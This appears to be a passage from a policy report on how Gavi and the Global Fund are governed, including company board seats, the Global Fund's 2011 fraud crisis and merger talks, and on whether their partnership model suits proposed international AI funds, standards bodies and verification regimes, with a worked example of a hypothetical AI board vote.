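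Still, Gavi's staff proposed a lower zero-dose target for 2026 to 2030 because nearly every country would receive less cash. The targets they took to the Board in July 2026 left the zero-dose number open until a technical group agreed on it (Gavi, 2026, meeting paper). The Board kept more ambitious overall goals of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths (Gavi, 2026, meeting summary).

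Gavi has done best at choosing, buying and introducing vaccines, which are the subjects its Board is best equipped to discuss. Reaching an unvaccinated child in a war zone depends more on health workers, roads and local trust, which recipient governments and civil society know more about than manufacturers do. Jaupart and colleagues found that a dollar Gavi spent on health systems raised DPT and measles vaccination coverage more than a dollar it spent on vaccines. The Board has nevertheless planned to cut funding for health systems.

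That pattern fits the complaint that recipients have too little say, but it doesn't prove it, because the pandemic closed clinics everywhere and a board of health ministers would have faced the same shortage of money.

### The Global Fund's 70 million lives

In 2025 the Global Fund said that the programmes it supports had saved 70 million lives since 2002. For each country and year, modellers estimate how many people would have died of AIDS, tuberculosis or malaria without treatment and prevention, then subtract the number who did die. If 600 of 1,000 tuberculosis patients would have died without treatment, and 50 die despite treatment, the calculation gives 550 lives saved.

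This is a reasonable way to measure what medicine has achieved against the three diseases. It is much less useful for measuring what the Global Fund has achieved, because the total covers national programmes that governments and other donors also pay for. PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme, can count many of the same people. The calculation also uses a world without treatment as its baseline, when the useful comparison for judging the organisation would be a world in which donors had sent their money through another channel.

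Researchers also have more trouble finding a comparison group for the Global Fund than for Gavi. Its grants grew in the same years as PEPFAR's, often in the same countries, and both paid for HIV drugs as prices fell sharply. A drop in deaths after a Global Fund grant arrives could be due to the grant, PEPFAR's money or cheaper drugs.

### The crisis of 2011

The Global Fund's Board had to deal with its own shortcomings during the organisation's worst crisis. In January 2011 the Associated Press reported on fraud that the inspector general had uncovered in several countries. About $34 million was in question, a tiny share of the $13 billion the Global Fund had paid out by then, but Germany and other donors held back money. The Global Fund asked a High-Level Panel to examine its financial controls. The panel, led by Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana, and Michael Leavitt, a former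 American health secretary, reported that September. It thought the organisation was still run like an emergency operation, and urged it to manage risk properly, strengthen its internal governance and change how it approved grants.

The Board considered new bylaws in Accra two months later. The old bylaws gave the Board a long list of powers, from choosing the executive director to validating the criteria for projects, but did not mention risk. The draft in the Global Fund's *Governance Reforms* (2011) replaced the list with six core functions, including risk management. It set up three committees (strategy and impact, finance and operations, and audit and ethics) and a group of committee leaders to coordinate them. The inspector general would report to the Board through the audit committee. Gabriel Jaramillo, a retired banker who had served on the panel, took over management in early 2012.

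The draft left the seats and votes as they were, so the reformers evidently thought the problem was the Board's working methods rather than its membership. But the episode weakens the argument that companies should have votes because they bring the skills of large organisations. Business had sat on the Board for nine years, and the Board had still not made risk one of its formal duties. One member in 20 could hardly have fixed this alone, but it suggests that a board with a business seat still needs good committees and auditors.

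The controls seem to have improved since then. In its summary of the July 2026 Board meeting, the Global Fund (2026) reported that its inspector general had found the Fund "well governed and well controlled", with no weakness serious enough to stop it from meeting its objectives. The inspector general reports to the Board, so this is not a fully independent view of the Board. According to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026), the inspector general had also warned in February of persistent risks in financial controls and conflicts of interest, and of a growing risk of fraud, while working with a budget 16 per cent smaller than the year before.

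### What happens at Board meetings

Meeting records give some idea of how the Global Fund's Board works. In February 2026 it met for three days to discuss 14 agenda items and took four decisions. Two adopted the agenda and appointed a rapporteur. The other two, on the money available for 2027 to 2029 and on catalytic investments, were important, but members spent most of the meeting commenting on plans that staff presented.

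The United States cast the only recorded opposing vote, against the catalytic investments. It lost even though it is the Global Fund's largest donor, so the Board's rules do limit a powerful member that stands alone, at least in Board meetings. Gavi's experience over thimerosal suggests that the same government can have more influence by withholding money.

Some participants declared interests at the start of the Global Fund meeting, and the ethics officer decided that none of them needed to recuse themselves. At Gavi two months earlier, seven members had recused themselves from a single decision. The difference is partly due to the agendas, since Gavi's Board was choosing vaccines to guarantee. But the Global Fund's members also discussed how to influence medicine markets and approved money that would help do this, so the Fund's looser approach to conflicts may be another reason.

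The minutes are as vague as Gavi's about who speaks. They attribute even the remark that companies could help to reach communities only to "one constituency". Researchers therefore can't use them to measure whether donors talk more than recipients, or whether the business member changes anyone's mind. The minutes were also slow to become public, because the Board did not approve them until May.

The record on speed is mixed, and it reflects the staff as much as the Board. Donors began to change their plans in February 2025, but the Global Fund didn't start revising its grants until May. It then cut $1.4 billion from countries' budgets. The inspector general visited five countries and was broadly satisfied with the process, though people there complained about the deadlines. The Global Fund moved quickly to introduce the HIV drug lenacapavir, which 49,000 people had received by the end of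 June 2026. Gavi paused applications for many new vaccine programmes in May 2025, when it didn't know how much money it would have. A year later, 42 of them were still awaiting release, though a faster board would not have helped much without more money.

### Other explanations for good results

The boards are only one possible cause of these results, and probably not the most important. According to Dykstra and colleagues, by 2012 Gavi was spending about six times as much per person on vaccines in eligible countries as those countries' governments were. Vaccines and HIV drugs work well and cost little for the good they do. UNICEF buys Gavi's vaccines and WHO checks their quality. A very different board with the same money, products and partners might have done just as well.

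Gavi's history allows a rough test. Until 2009, manufacturers had no vote on the board that controlled spending. They gained one when Gavi's two boards merged. If this change made Gavi more effective, it should have achieved more per dollar afterwards. Jaupart and colleagues found that Gavi's effect on vaccination rates grew through its first three funding phases, up to 2015, but more slowly than its spending, so it achieved less per dollar. This is probably because Gavi had moved on to more expensive vaccines. Any effect of the new Board, good or bad, is too small to distinguish from the effects of changes like that.

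Organisations without company votes have also done well. By 2000 the countries that first qualified for Gavi's help were already vaccinating more than 60 per cent of infants against DPT, after years of work led by WHO and UNICEF. PAHO has bought vaccines for Latin America since 1977. Gavi's effect looked larger when Jaupart and colleagues left that region out of their comparison, which suggests that PAHO's members had been doing relatively well without Gavi. PEPFAR, which answers to the American government and has no board of companies and recipients, says it has saved more than 25 million lives.

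Supporters of Gavi's model can reply that the older agencies had stopped making progress. In 2000 only about 20 per cent of infants in those countries received hepatitis B vaccine, and almost none received the newer and more expensive vaccines. Gavi made the most difference with these vaccines, and it invited manufacturers onto its Board in order to introduce them. This is the best evidence for the model, although the Gates Foundation's first grant could explain the improvement just as well.

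*How to evaluate the implementation of complex health programmes in low-income settings* reports that after years of conventional evaluations, Gavi still had limited evidence on how, or whether, its investments improved immunisation programmes. Gavi then paid for closer studies in Bangladesh, Mozambique, Uganda and Zambia from 2013 to 2018. If Gavi found it hard to trace the effect of a grant in one country, the effect of a board seat must be even harder to trace.

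### Duplication and the talk of a merger

The two boards have a poor record of preventing duplication, even though they bring everyone together and their members can see what other organisations are doing. The Global Fund and Gavi both fund work against malaria, and both give countries money for supply chains, data systems and health workers. A health ministry has to apply and report to each of them separately.

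The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), through which donor governments review the international bodies they fund, compared the mandates of nine health organisations. According to a summary in the Global Fund's slides for its July 2026 Board meeting (Global Fund, 2026), MOPAN found that mandates expand but never shrink, that they don't add up to a coherent whole within countries, and that the causes lie in how organisations raise money, govern themselves and answer for their work. The Global Fund objected that MOPAN had relied too much on documents and so missed much of what happens in countries. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't explain why ministries have to complete two sets of forms.

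MOPAN's criticism covers more than the partnerships, so mixed boards can't be the only cause, but they haven't solved the problem either. Germany, Japan and Britain vote on both boards, and WHO and the World Bank sit on both. These members could have pushed the Global Fund and Gavi to work together long before money ran short.

By February 2026 a joint task force, helped by the consulting firm McKinsey, had examined 12 areas in which Gavi and the Global Fund might combine their work. The Global Fund's committees and members of Gavi's Board told the task force to concentrate on practical help for countries and to set aside large structural changes for now, including the merger some people had hoped for. At the Global Fund's Board discussion that month, one constituency warned that donors' contributions to the two organisations were not interchangeable, and another worried about losing the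 Global Fund's values and inclusive model. Others wanted to consider selected changes to structure or governance, short of a merger, if countries would benefit.

By July the task force had narrowed its work to five areas:

- less paperwork for countries that apply for grants and report on them
- coordinated support for malaria programmes
- coordinated support for health systems
- possible joint work on tuberculosis, including new vaccines
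- savings in functions such as finance and IT

The Global Fund's Board reviewed these plans but did not vote on a merger in February or July. Caution was defensible because a merger would take money and staff time, both organisations were already shrinking, and countries would gain little if two sets of officials just moved into one building. But the people advising caution also had an interest in the result. A merged organisation would need only one board, so many constituencies would lose a seat or have to share one, and the business and foundation members would have to renegotiate their places.

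The question may come up again in a wider review that WHO is hosting. The review's task force is to have 24 members: 14 from countries, five from health funds including Gavi and the Global Fund, four from UN bodies and the World Bank, and one from a regional health organisation. No places are reserved for companies or private foundations. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, is due to consider the recommendations in May 2027. The Assembly has no authority over Gavi or the Global Fund, which are Swiss foundations, so a merger would still need the consent of both boards.

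## Whether the model suits international AI institutions

Since 2023, researchers and UN officials have named Gavi and the Global Fund as models for new international AI bodies. They mostly want the new bodies to buy things that poorer countries can't afford, as these two organisations do, and have given less thought to who would vote on their boards. Whether a company should have a vote depends largely on whether the new body would pay AI companies, work with them or restrain them.

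### Who has proposed copying the partnerships

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A scientific commission would assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. A safety project would gather researchers on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Only the fourth body, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", is modelled on Gavi and the Global Fund. It would buy access to advanced AI from the companies that develop it, or pay them to adapt it, for societies that the market serves badly.

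Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why the market might fail these societies. An AI system may not work well in their languages, it may cost too much, and a company protecting its secrets may not give local developers enough access to build on it. More speculatively, they suggested that governments could offer access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward for accepting stricter AI rules. They did not propose a board or a voting rule for the Collaborative. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that might have sold to the Collaborative, but under the paper's proposal a separate body would handle standards and monitoring.

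*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) finds the same division in the wider literature. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Gavi and the Global Fund are examples of the model for distributing benefits. Enforcing limits is a separate model, which writers usually compare with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

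The UN took up the idea of a fund in 2024. Its advisory body on AI had 39 members, including technology executives, officials and academics (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would take money and gifts in kind from governments and companies, and provide shared computing power, data and testing tools. An "independent governance structure" would manage it. That phrase could describe almost any board. The advisory body left verification and enforcement to stronger institutions that might be needed later.

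The most detailed plan is in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report from UN Secretary-General António Guterres to the General Assembly. It proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go mainly to countries with almost no AI capacity, to help them acquire basic computing power, data, skills and a national strategy within two to four years.

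Guterres's report recommends the Global Fund's independent review panel, its practice of tying payments to results, and a "multi-stakeholder board with balanced representation". It also borrows the idea of vaccine bonds from Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the cash at once. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. Guterres thinks similar bonds could pay for data centres.

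The plan is vague about what role companies would have. In one place, it gives operational decisions to a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other interested groups, and puts smaller donors and civil society on an advisory group, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". In another, it recommends a board like the Global Fund's, where business has a vote. Depending on which passage governments followed, an AI company could have a vote, a chance to give advice or no formal role.

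### What exists in December 2026

The UN's AI fund is still a proposal. In February 2026, Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July, he promised recommendations for the fund "soon" and said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres had called for. A UN page that tracks the work, *Objective 5.9*, marks the submission of the 2025 report as a completed milestone. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office on 31 December.

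The closest thing to a mixed AI fund is Current AI, a grant-making foundation launched at a Paris summit in February 2025. It began with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for public-interest AI projects, according to Fortune (2025). The French government and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, led the funding. Free Malaysia Today's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025) adds Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria to the list of governments. The launch announcement, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), names Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur and McGovern foundations as other funders.

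Current AI therefore has the same mix of donors as the Global Fund, but it is unclear whether any company or foundation has a vote. Google and Salesforce are "core partners", a title that reflects their support but doesn't necessarily give them a seat. Until Current AI's voting rules are clear, neither supporters nor critics of company votes can use it as a precedent.

AI companies vote on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings companies together with academics and civil society. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. At the start, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, Google and DeepMind shared one, and six directors came from non-profit organisations. Companies have a far larger share of the seats there than on either health board. But the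 Partnership on AI doesn't regulate its members or buy their products with public money, so much less depends on how they vote.

Governments have also started schemes. The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion initiative to support AI in Africa, and more than a tenth of the money was being put to use by November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The office involved finances Emirati exporters, sometimes by lending to governments that buy from them. African countries may get useful data centres, but the arrangement is nearly the reverse of Gavi's, because the money helps particular sellers find customers and does nothing to make sellers compete. In November, the United States, Australia, India and Japan endorsed a smaller programme for the Indo-Pacific, which EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026)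 links to a commitment of more than $85 million.

China has chosen a more traditional form for the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that is closer to WHO than to Gavi. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and ten African states, signed an agreement to set it up, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

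### The case for a fund

Poorer countries have little computing power. The UN's advisory body found that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters suitable for training large AI models was in a developing country. Expertise in government is also scarce. According to Guterres's report, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. A health ministry in such a country has to negotiate alone with companies that know far more about the product. A fund could employ people who understand the contracts and combine many ministries' orders, as UNICEF does for vaccines.

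Combining orders helps most when a company has to spend money up front to serve poorer customers. Suppose it costs $5 million to adapt an AI model to a widely spoken African language and $2 a year to serve each user. With 500,000 users in the first year, the company must charge $12 each to recover its costs. If a fund guarantees 5 million users, the company can charge $3. Gavi's volume guarantees used the same logic, and guarantees like these would address Ho and colleagues' complaint that companies neglect some languages.

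The model works less well for computing time. Gavi is such a large customer that a company hoping to sell vaccines in poorer countries can hardly ignore it. A $3 billion AI fund would be a minor customer by Guterres's own comparison, and it would compete for the same machines with buyers who could pay more, as COVAX had to for vaccines. It might do better to ask for spare capacity, or for access to finished AI models, which a company can offer cheaply in poor countries without lowering its prices elsewhere. The company would want assurances that nobody would resell this access in richer markets, a condition vaccine makers also set when they joined Gavi.

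Supporters can also argue that companies own most of the technology, so a fund needs their cooperation. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggest sharing access to computing power through a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Guterres's report openly describes a commercial bargain in which companies would offer computing credits or training at a discount or without profit, and gain new customers and recruits in poorer countries. Companies would know how much capacity they could spare and when, which is a good reason to have them at meetings but, as with vaccines, a much weaker reason to let them vote.

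The model is also attractive because it can be set up quickly. Governments could set up a Swiss foundation without a treaty, and the Global Fund's Board first met nine months after Kofi Annan called for the fund. The AI fund has had no such start, more than two years after the advisory body proposed it. The difference seems to be money, since donors had offered both health organisations large sums before their boards first met.

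One of Guterres's ideas for raising money is to ask large technology platforms to contribute 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. His report cites Unitaid's charge on airline tickets, which has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. But the AI contribution would be voluntary, and a platform that paid could not be sure that its competitors would too.

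### Where AI differs from vaccines

Gavi can concentrate on buying because WHO judges whether a vaccine is good enough. Gavi doesn't license vaccine makers or inspect their factories, and the companies on its Board have no vote on whether a product passes. No organisation judges AI products like this for all poorer countries. An AI fund would have to do its own testing, rely on national testing institutes or trust the sellers. If it tested products itself, its board would be responsible for judging the products of companies that might sit on it, a conflict that Gavi's Board mostly avoids.

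People also need less to benefit from a vaccine than from an AI service. A child who gets the right doses has some protection even if the family has no electricity. An AI service requires power, an internet connection and people who know how to use it, and a third of the world's population is still offline, as Guterres noted in July. For this reason, Ho and colleagues doubted that their Collaborative would help poorer countries more than other kinds of aid would. A fund could spend its money on training and connections instead, but AI companies would then have less to contribute and a weaker claim to a board seat.

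A long-term price ceiling would also suit AI less well than vaccines. Gavi's pneumococcal contracts fixed a maximum price for ten years, which gave companies a reason to build factories. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about tenfold every two years. If prices fell at the same rate, a ceiling that was fair at the start would be ten times too high after two years. An AI fund would need short contracts or a price that fell automatically, so it could offer companies less certainty in return for a discount.

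Unlike a measles vaccine, the most powerful AI systems can do harm in the wrong hands. Ho and colleagues feared that a body created to share advanced AI could spread dangerous capabilities, and suggested excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. Maas and Villalobos describe Gavi and the Global Fund as distributing benefits without restriction, and contrast them with the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which attaches conditions. The fuel bank may be the better precedent for the strongest models, but Gavi's approach is adequate for translation tools, public data sets and modest amounts of computing time, which is roughly what the UN's advisory body had in mind.

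Finally, a voluntary fund has no authority over companies that stay out. It can set conditions for those that want its money or a place at its meetings, but a developer with plenty of rich customers needs neither. This matters little if the aim is to buy access to AI, because the fund can buy from another seller. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building something dangerous, the weakness is decisive, because a single company outside the agreement could build it.

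### Four tasks and the company's place in each

The table shows who would do what if an international AI body took on each task. The last column is a judgement based on evidence from Gavi and the Global Fund.

| Task | Buyer | Seller or supplier | Regulated party | Place for companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying for access | The fund, for poorer countries | Cloud companies and AI developers | None, though users may have to accept conditions | Speak, but not vote |
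| Sharing safety research | Governments and foundations that fund the research | Developers that provide models and staff | None | Vote on the research programme, but not on findings about their own models |
| Setting standards | None | None | AI developers | Speak, but not vote |
| Verifying limits on development | None | None | Developers, owners of data centres and the governments that host them | Stay out of decisions, but answer inspectors and appeal |

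#### Paying for access

The comparison with Gavi is closest for an institution that buys from AI companies. An AI company on its board would, like a vaccine maker on Gavi's, have useful knowledge and an obvious interest in larger orders. Gavi's experience suggests that a vote would add little to what the company could contribute by speaking, and the board would have to bar the company from voting whenever it chose a supplier.

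The UN's plan could also give a company that sells computing a seat on the fund's steering committee. Donors would sit on the committee, and companies could give computing credits, which the fund might count as donations. A company that gave credits with a list price of $100 million, which cost it $20 million to provide, might then rank alongside a government that gave $100 million in cash. The recipients would also learn to build their systems on the company's products. A fund could prevent this by valuing gifts at what they cost the giver and giving no votes for gifts in kind.

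Foundations need a similar rule. A foundation that holds shares in AI companies, or supports an AI laboratory, may stand to gain from the fund's purchases even though it is a charity. An AI fund could go further than Gavi by requiring foundations to declare their investments and grants, and letting them vote only on decisions where they have no such interest.

Seats for poorer countries won't be enough unless the fund also pays for staff to advise their delegates. Maas and Villalobos cite Veale and colleagues, who complain of a "paradox of participation" in which AI initiatives invite people from poorer countries without providing the resources or reforms they need to participate meaningfully. Recipient governments on the two health boards already have this problem, and contracts for computing power are at least as hard to follow as contracts for bed nets.

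#### Sharing safety research

In the AI safety project that Ho and colleagues proposed, leading researchers would work together to make advanced systems reliable and hard to misuse, with large amounts of computing power and access to developers' models. AI companies would supply much of what the researchers studied and would benefit from the results along with everyone else. They would therefore have less reason to steer the work for commercial gain than a company has when a fund is buying its products.

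This is the best case for a company vote. Developers know which problems appear in practice and which experiments their systems can support, and they may lend models and staff more willingly if they help choose the research. The equal numbers at the Partnership on AI would still be excessive for a government-funded project, where one or two company votes out of twenty would be enough.

Even here, some decisions affect companies directly. Developers worry that outsiders could copy their models. Ho and colleagues noted that researchers can design tests for a model's dangerous abilities through an ordinary online connection, but need its internal files to study how it works. A company shouldn't vote on how much access its competitors must give, or on whether to publish a dangerous flaw in its own model. It should have a short, fixed period to correct errors and repair the flaw before publication.

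The UN's new scientific panel on AI offers a looser arrangement. When it released a brief on the risk of losing control of AI in September 2026, Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel can thus use the laboratories' knowledge without giving them decision-making power. But it only assesses evidence, while a project that ran its own experiments would need firmer commitments of models and computing power.

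#### Setting standards

A standards body would decide things like which tests developers should run before they release a model, or how they should protect it from theft, rather than buy products. Vaccine makers on Gavi's Board don't vote on the safety rules for their own vaccines, so a developer with a vote on these standards would be more like a drug company with a vote at the agency that approves its drugs.

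An international AI institution would still have to consult companies. They know what a test costs and whether it measures anything useful, and regulators who don't ask them may write rules that no one can follow. Ho and colleagues allowed for a standards body with non-government members, and warned that international standards take a long time to agree while AI changes quickly. Company engineers could speed up drafting, but they could also favour rules that suit their employers, such as requiring a test that only the largest firms could afford. Publishing each company's comments would make this easier to spot.

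Recusal would not solve the conflict of interest on an AI standards body, because nearly every standard affects every developer. A company member would have to recuse itself from most votes or vote on its own obligations. At Gavi, manufacturers can at least vote on some matters without an obvious conflict.

A fund could nevertheless make standards more effective. Just as UNICEF buys only vaccines that meet WHO's standards, the fund could buy only AI products that had passed another body's tests, so companies that wanted its orders would have to have their products tested. Ho and colleagues mention a stronger incentive, taken from aviation, in which countries would refuse AI products from places that did not meet the standards, much as they refuse flights from countries without international certification. That would reach many more companies than a fund could, but only governments can impose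 such a ban.

#### Verifying limits on development

Limits on AI development have become a more urgent subject since the early proposals. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also expect companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Leaders and officials from countries including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore endorsed the call. Asianet Newsable does not list the United States or China among the supporters.

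Guterres warned the same month that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. All three objections apply to a partnership like Gavi. Its members join by choice, and even with a perfect board, the partnership would have no inspectors with a right to enter a company's premises and no power to make a company outside it stop.

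The IAEA is a more suitable model, but it developed slowly. Maas and Villalobos note that the agency began work in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and received stronger verification powers only in 1997. They also report doubts that governments would ever agree to such intrusive inspections for AI. An AI inspectorate might have one advantage, because training the largest models takes so much computing power that it leaves traces at data centres. Ho and colleagues suggested that automated monitoring might check large training runs without revealing commercial or state secrets.

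A company should have no part in deciding where inspectors go or whether it has broken a limit. It also should not sit silently in the room during those decisions, as Gavi often lets members with a conflict do, because advance notice would be enough to defeat an inspection. The company would still need a chance to explain its records and to challenge a mistaken finding before people independent of the inspectors.

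A fund could support limits indirectly by rewarding countries that accept them. Maas and Villalobos describe an argument by Stafford and Trager that a country with no hope of catching up in AI may prefer a share of the leader's technology to a race it would lose. But such a bargain appeals least to the leading countries, whose companies most need checking. Limits on them are more likely to come from an agreement between governments. Slodkowski reports that Washington proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. It would fall far short of inspection, but it would involve the two governments that a fund for poorer countries could least influence.

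### A hypothetical AI board

A hypothetical board has 20 votes in two groups of ten, and a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group, as at the Global Fund. The donor group consists of seven governments, one foundation and two AI companies. Company A rents out computing time and trains its own large AI models. Company B also trains large models and sells access to them through A's data centres. The board leaves recused members out of the count, as Gavi does.

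One motion would spend $300 million on three years of computing time from Company A for 40 poorer countries. Company A has to withdraw because it is the seller. Company B must also withdraw, because A is its business partner and some of the countries would use the computing time to run B's models. The foundation should withdraw too if it owns shares in either company. The 40 governments can vote if the board copies Gavi's exception for recipients, because the contract doesn't single out any one of them.

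The other motion would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power unless independent evaluators had approved them. Both companies would again have to withdraw. B would have to do so even if all its training runs were below the limit, because it would gain from a rule that slowed A.

Suppose that the implementer group approves both motions, the foundation has no conflict, and the companies want the purchase but not the restriction. Their recusal could then reverse both results:

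| | Buying computing time | Restricting training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other donor-group members in favour | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| How the companies would vote | Both yes | Both no |
| Result if the companies vote | 7 of 10, passes | 6 of 10, fails |
| Result if the companies withdraw | 5 of 8, fails | 6 of 8, passes |

If the two companies voted, they would approve a purchase from one of them and defeat a limit on both. Recusal corrects the vote count in each case, but it solves the underlying problem only for the purchase.

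With the companies out of the room, the remaining members can reject A's offer and ask for a better one. If they later accept, a contract obliges A to supply the computing time at the agreed price. Before the vote, A can still explain how soon it could deliver and what might go wrong. Both companies can also help choose the fund's staff and vote on programmes to train officials, provided they don't sell the training. They should lose their votes on a wider range of questions than vaccine makers do at Gavi. For example, they shouldn't vote on whether the fund should buy computing time at all or support freely available models instead, because that decision may be worth more to A than any single contract, even though it doesn't award one.

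The restriction passes six votes to two but may have no effect, because the board has no power to inspect A or B, and companies without seats haven't agreed to anything. The board could stop buying from any company that ignored the limit. But if A sells the fund $100 million of computing time a year and earns $50 billion from other customers, it would lose only about 0.2 per cent of its revenue. A might well accept that loss to finish a model it expected to be valuable.

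The two governments that voted no might also be the home governments of A and B. They would then have an interest in the result, since the companies pay taxes and may supply their armed forces, so a strict conflict rule would exclude them too. But they are also the governments best placed to turn the limit into law and enforce it. A board can buy computing time without the seller's vote, but to restrain a company it needs the consent of a government with authority over that company. Dividing the board into donors and recipients doesn't help, because the division that matters here is between countries that host the largest developers and countries that don't.

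The board would also have to revise the limit as technology improved, consider exemptions, order inspections and decide on penalties, and A and B would have to recuse themselves each time. They could still give technical evidence, open their records to inspectors and appeal against a finding without having a vote, as companies without a seat would have to do.
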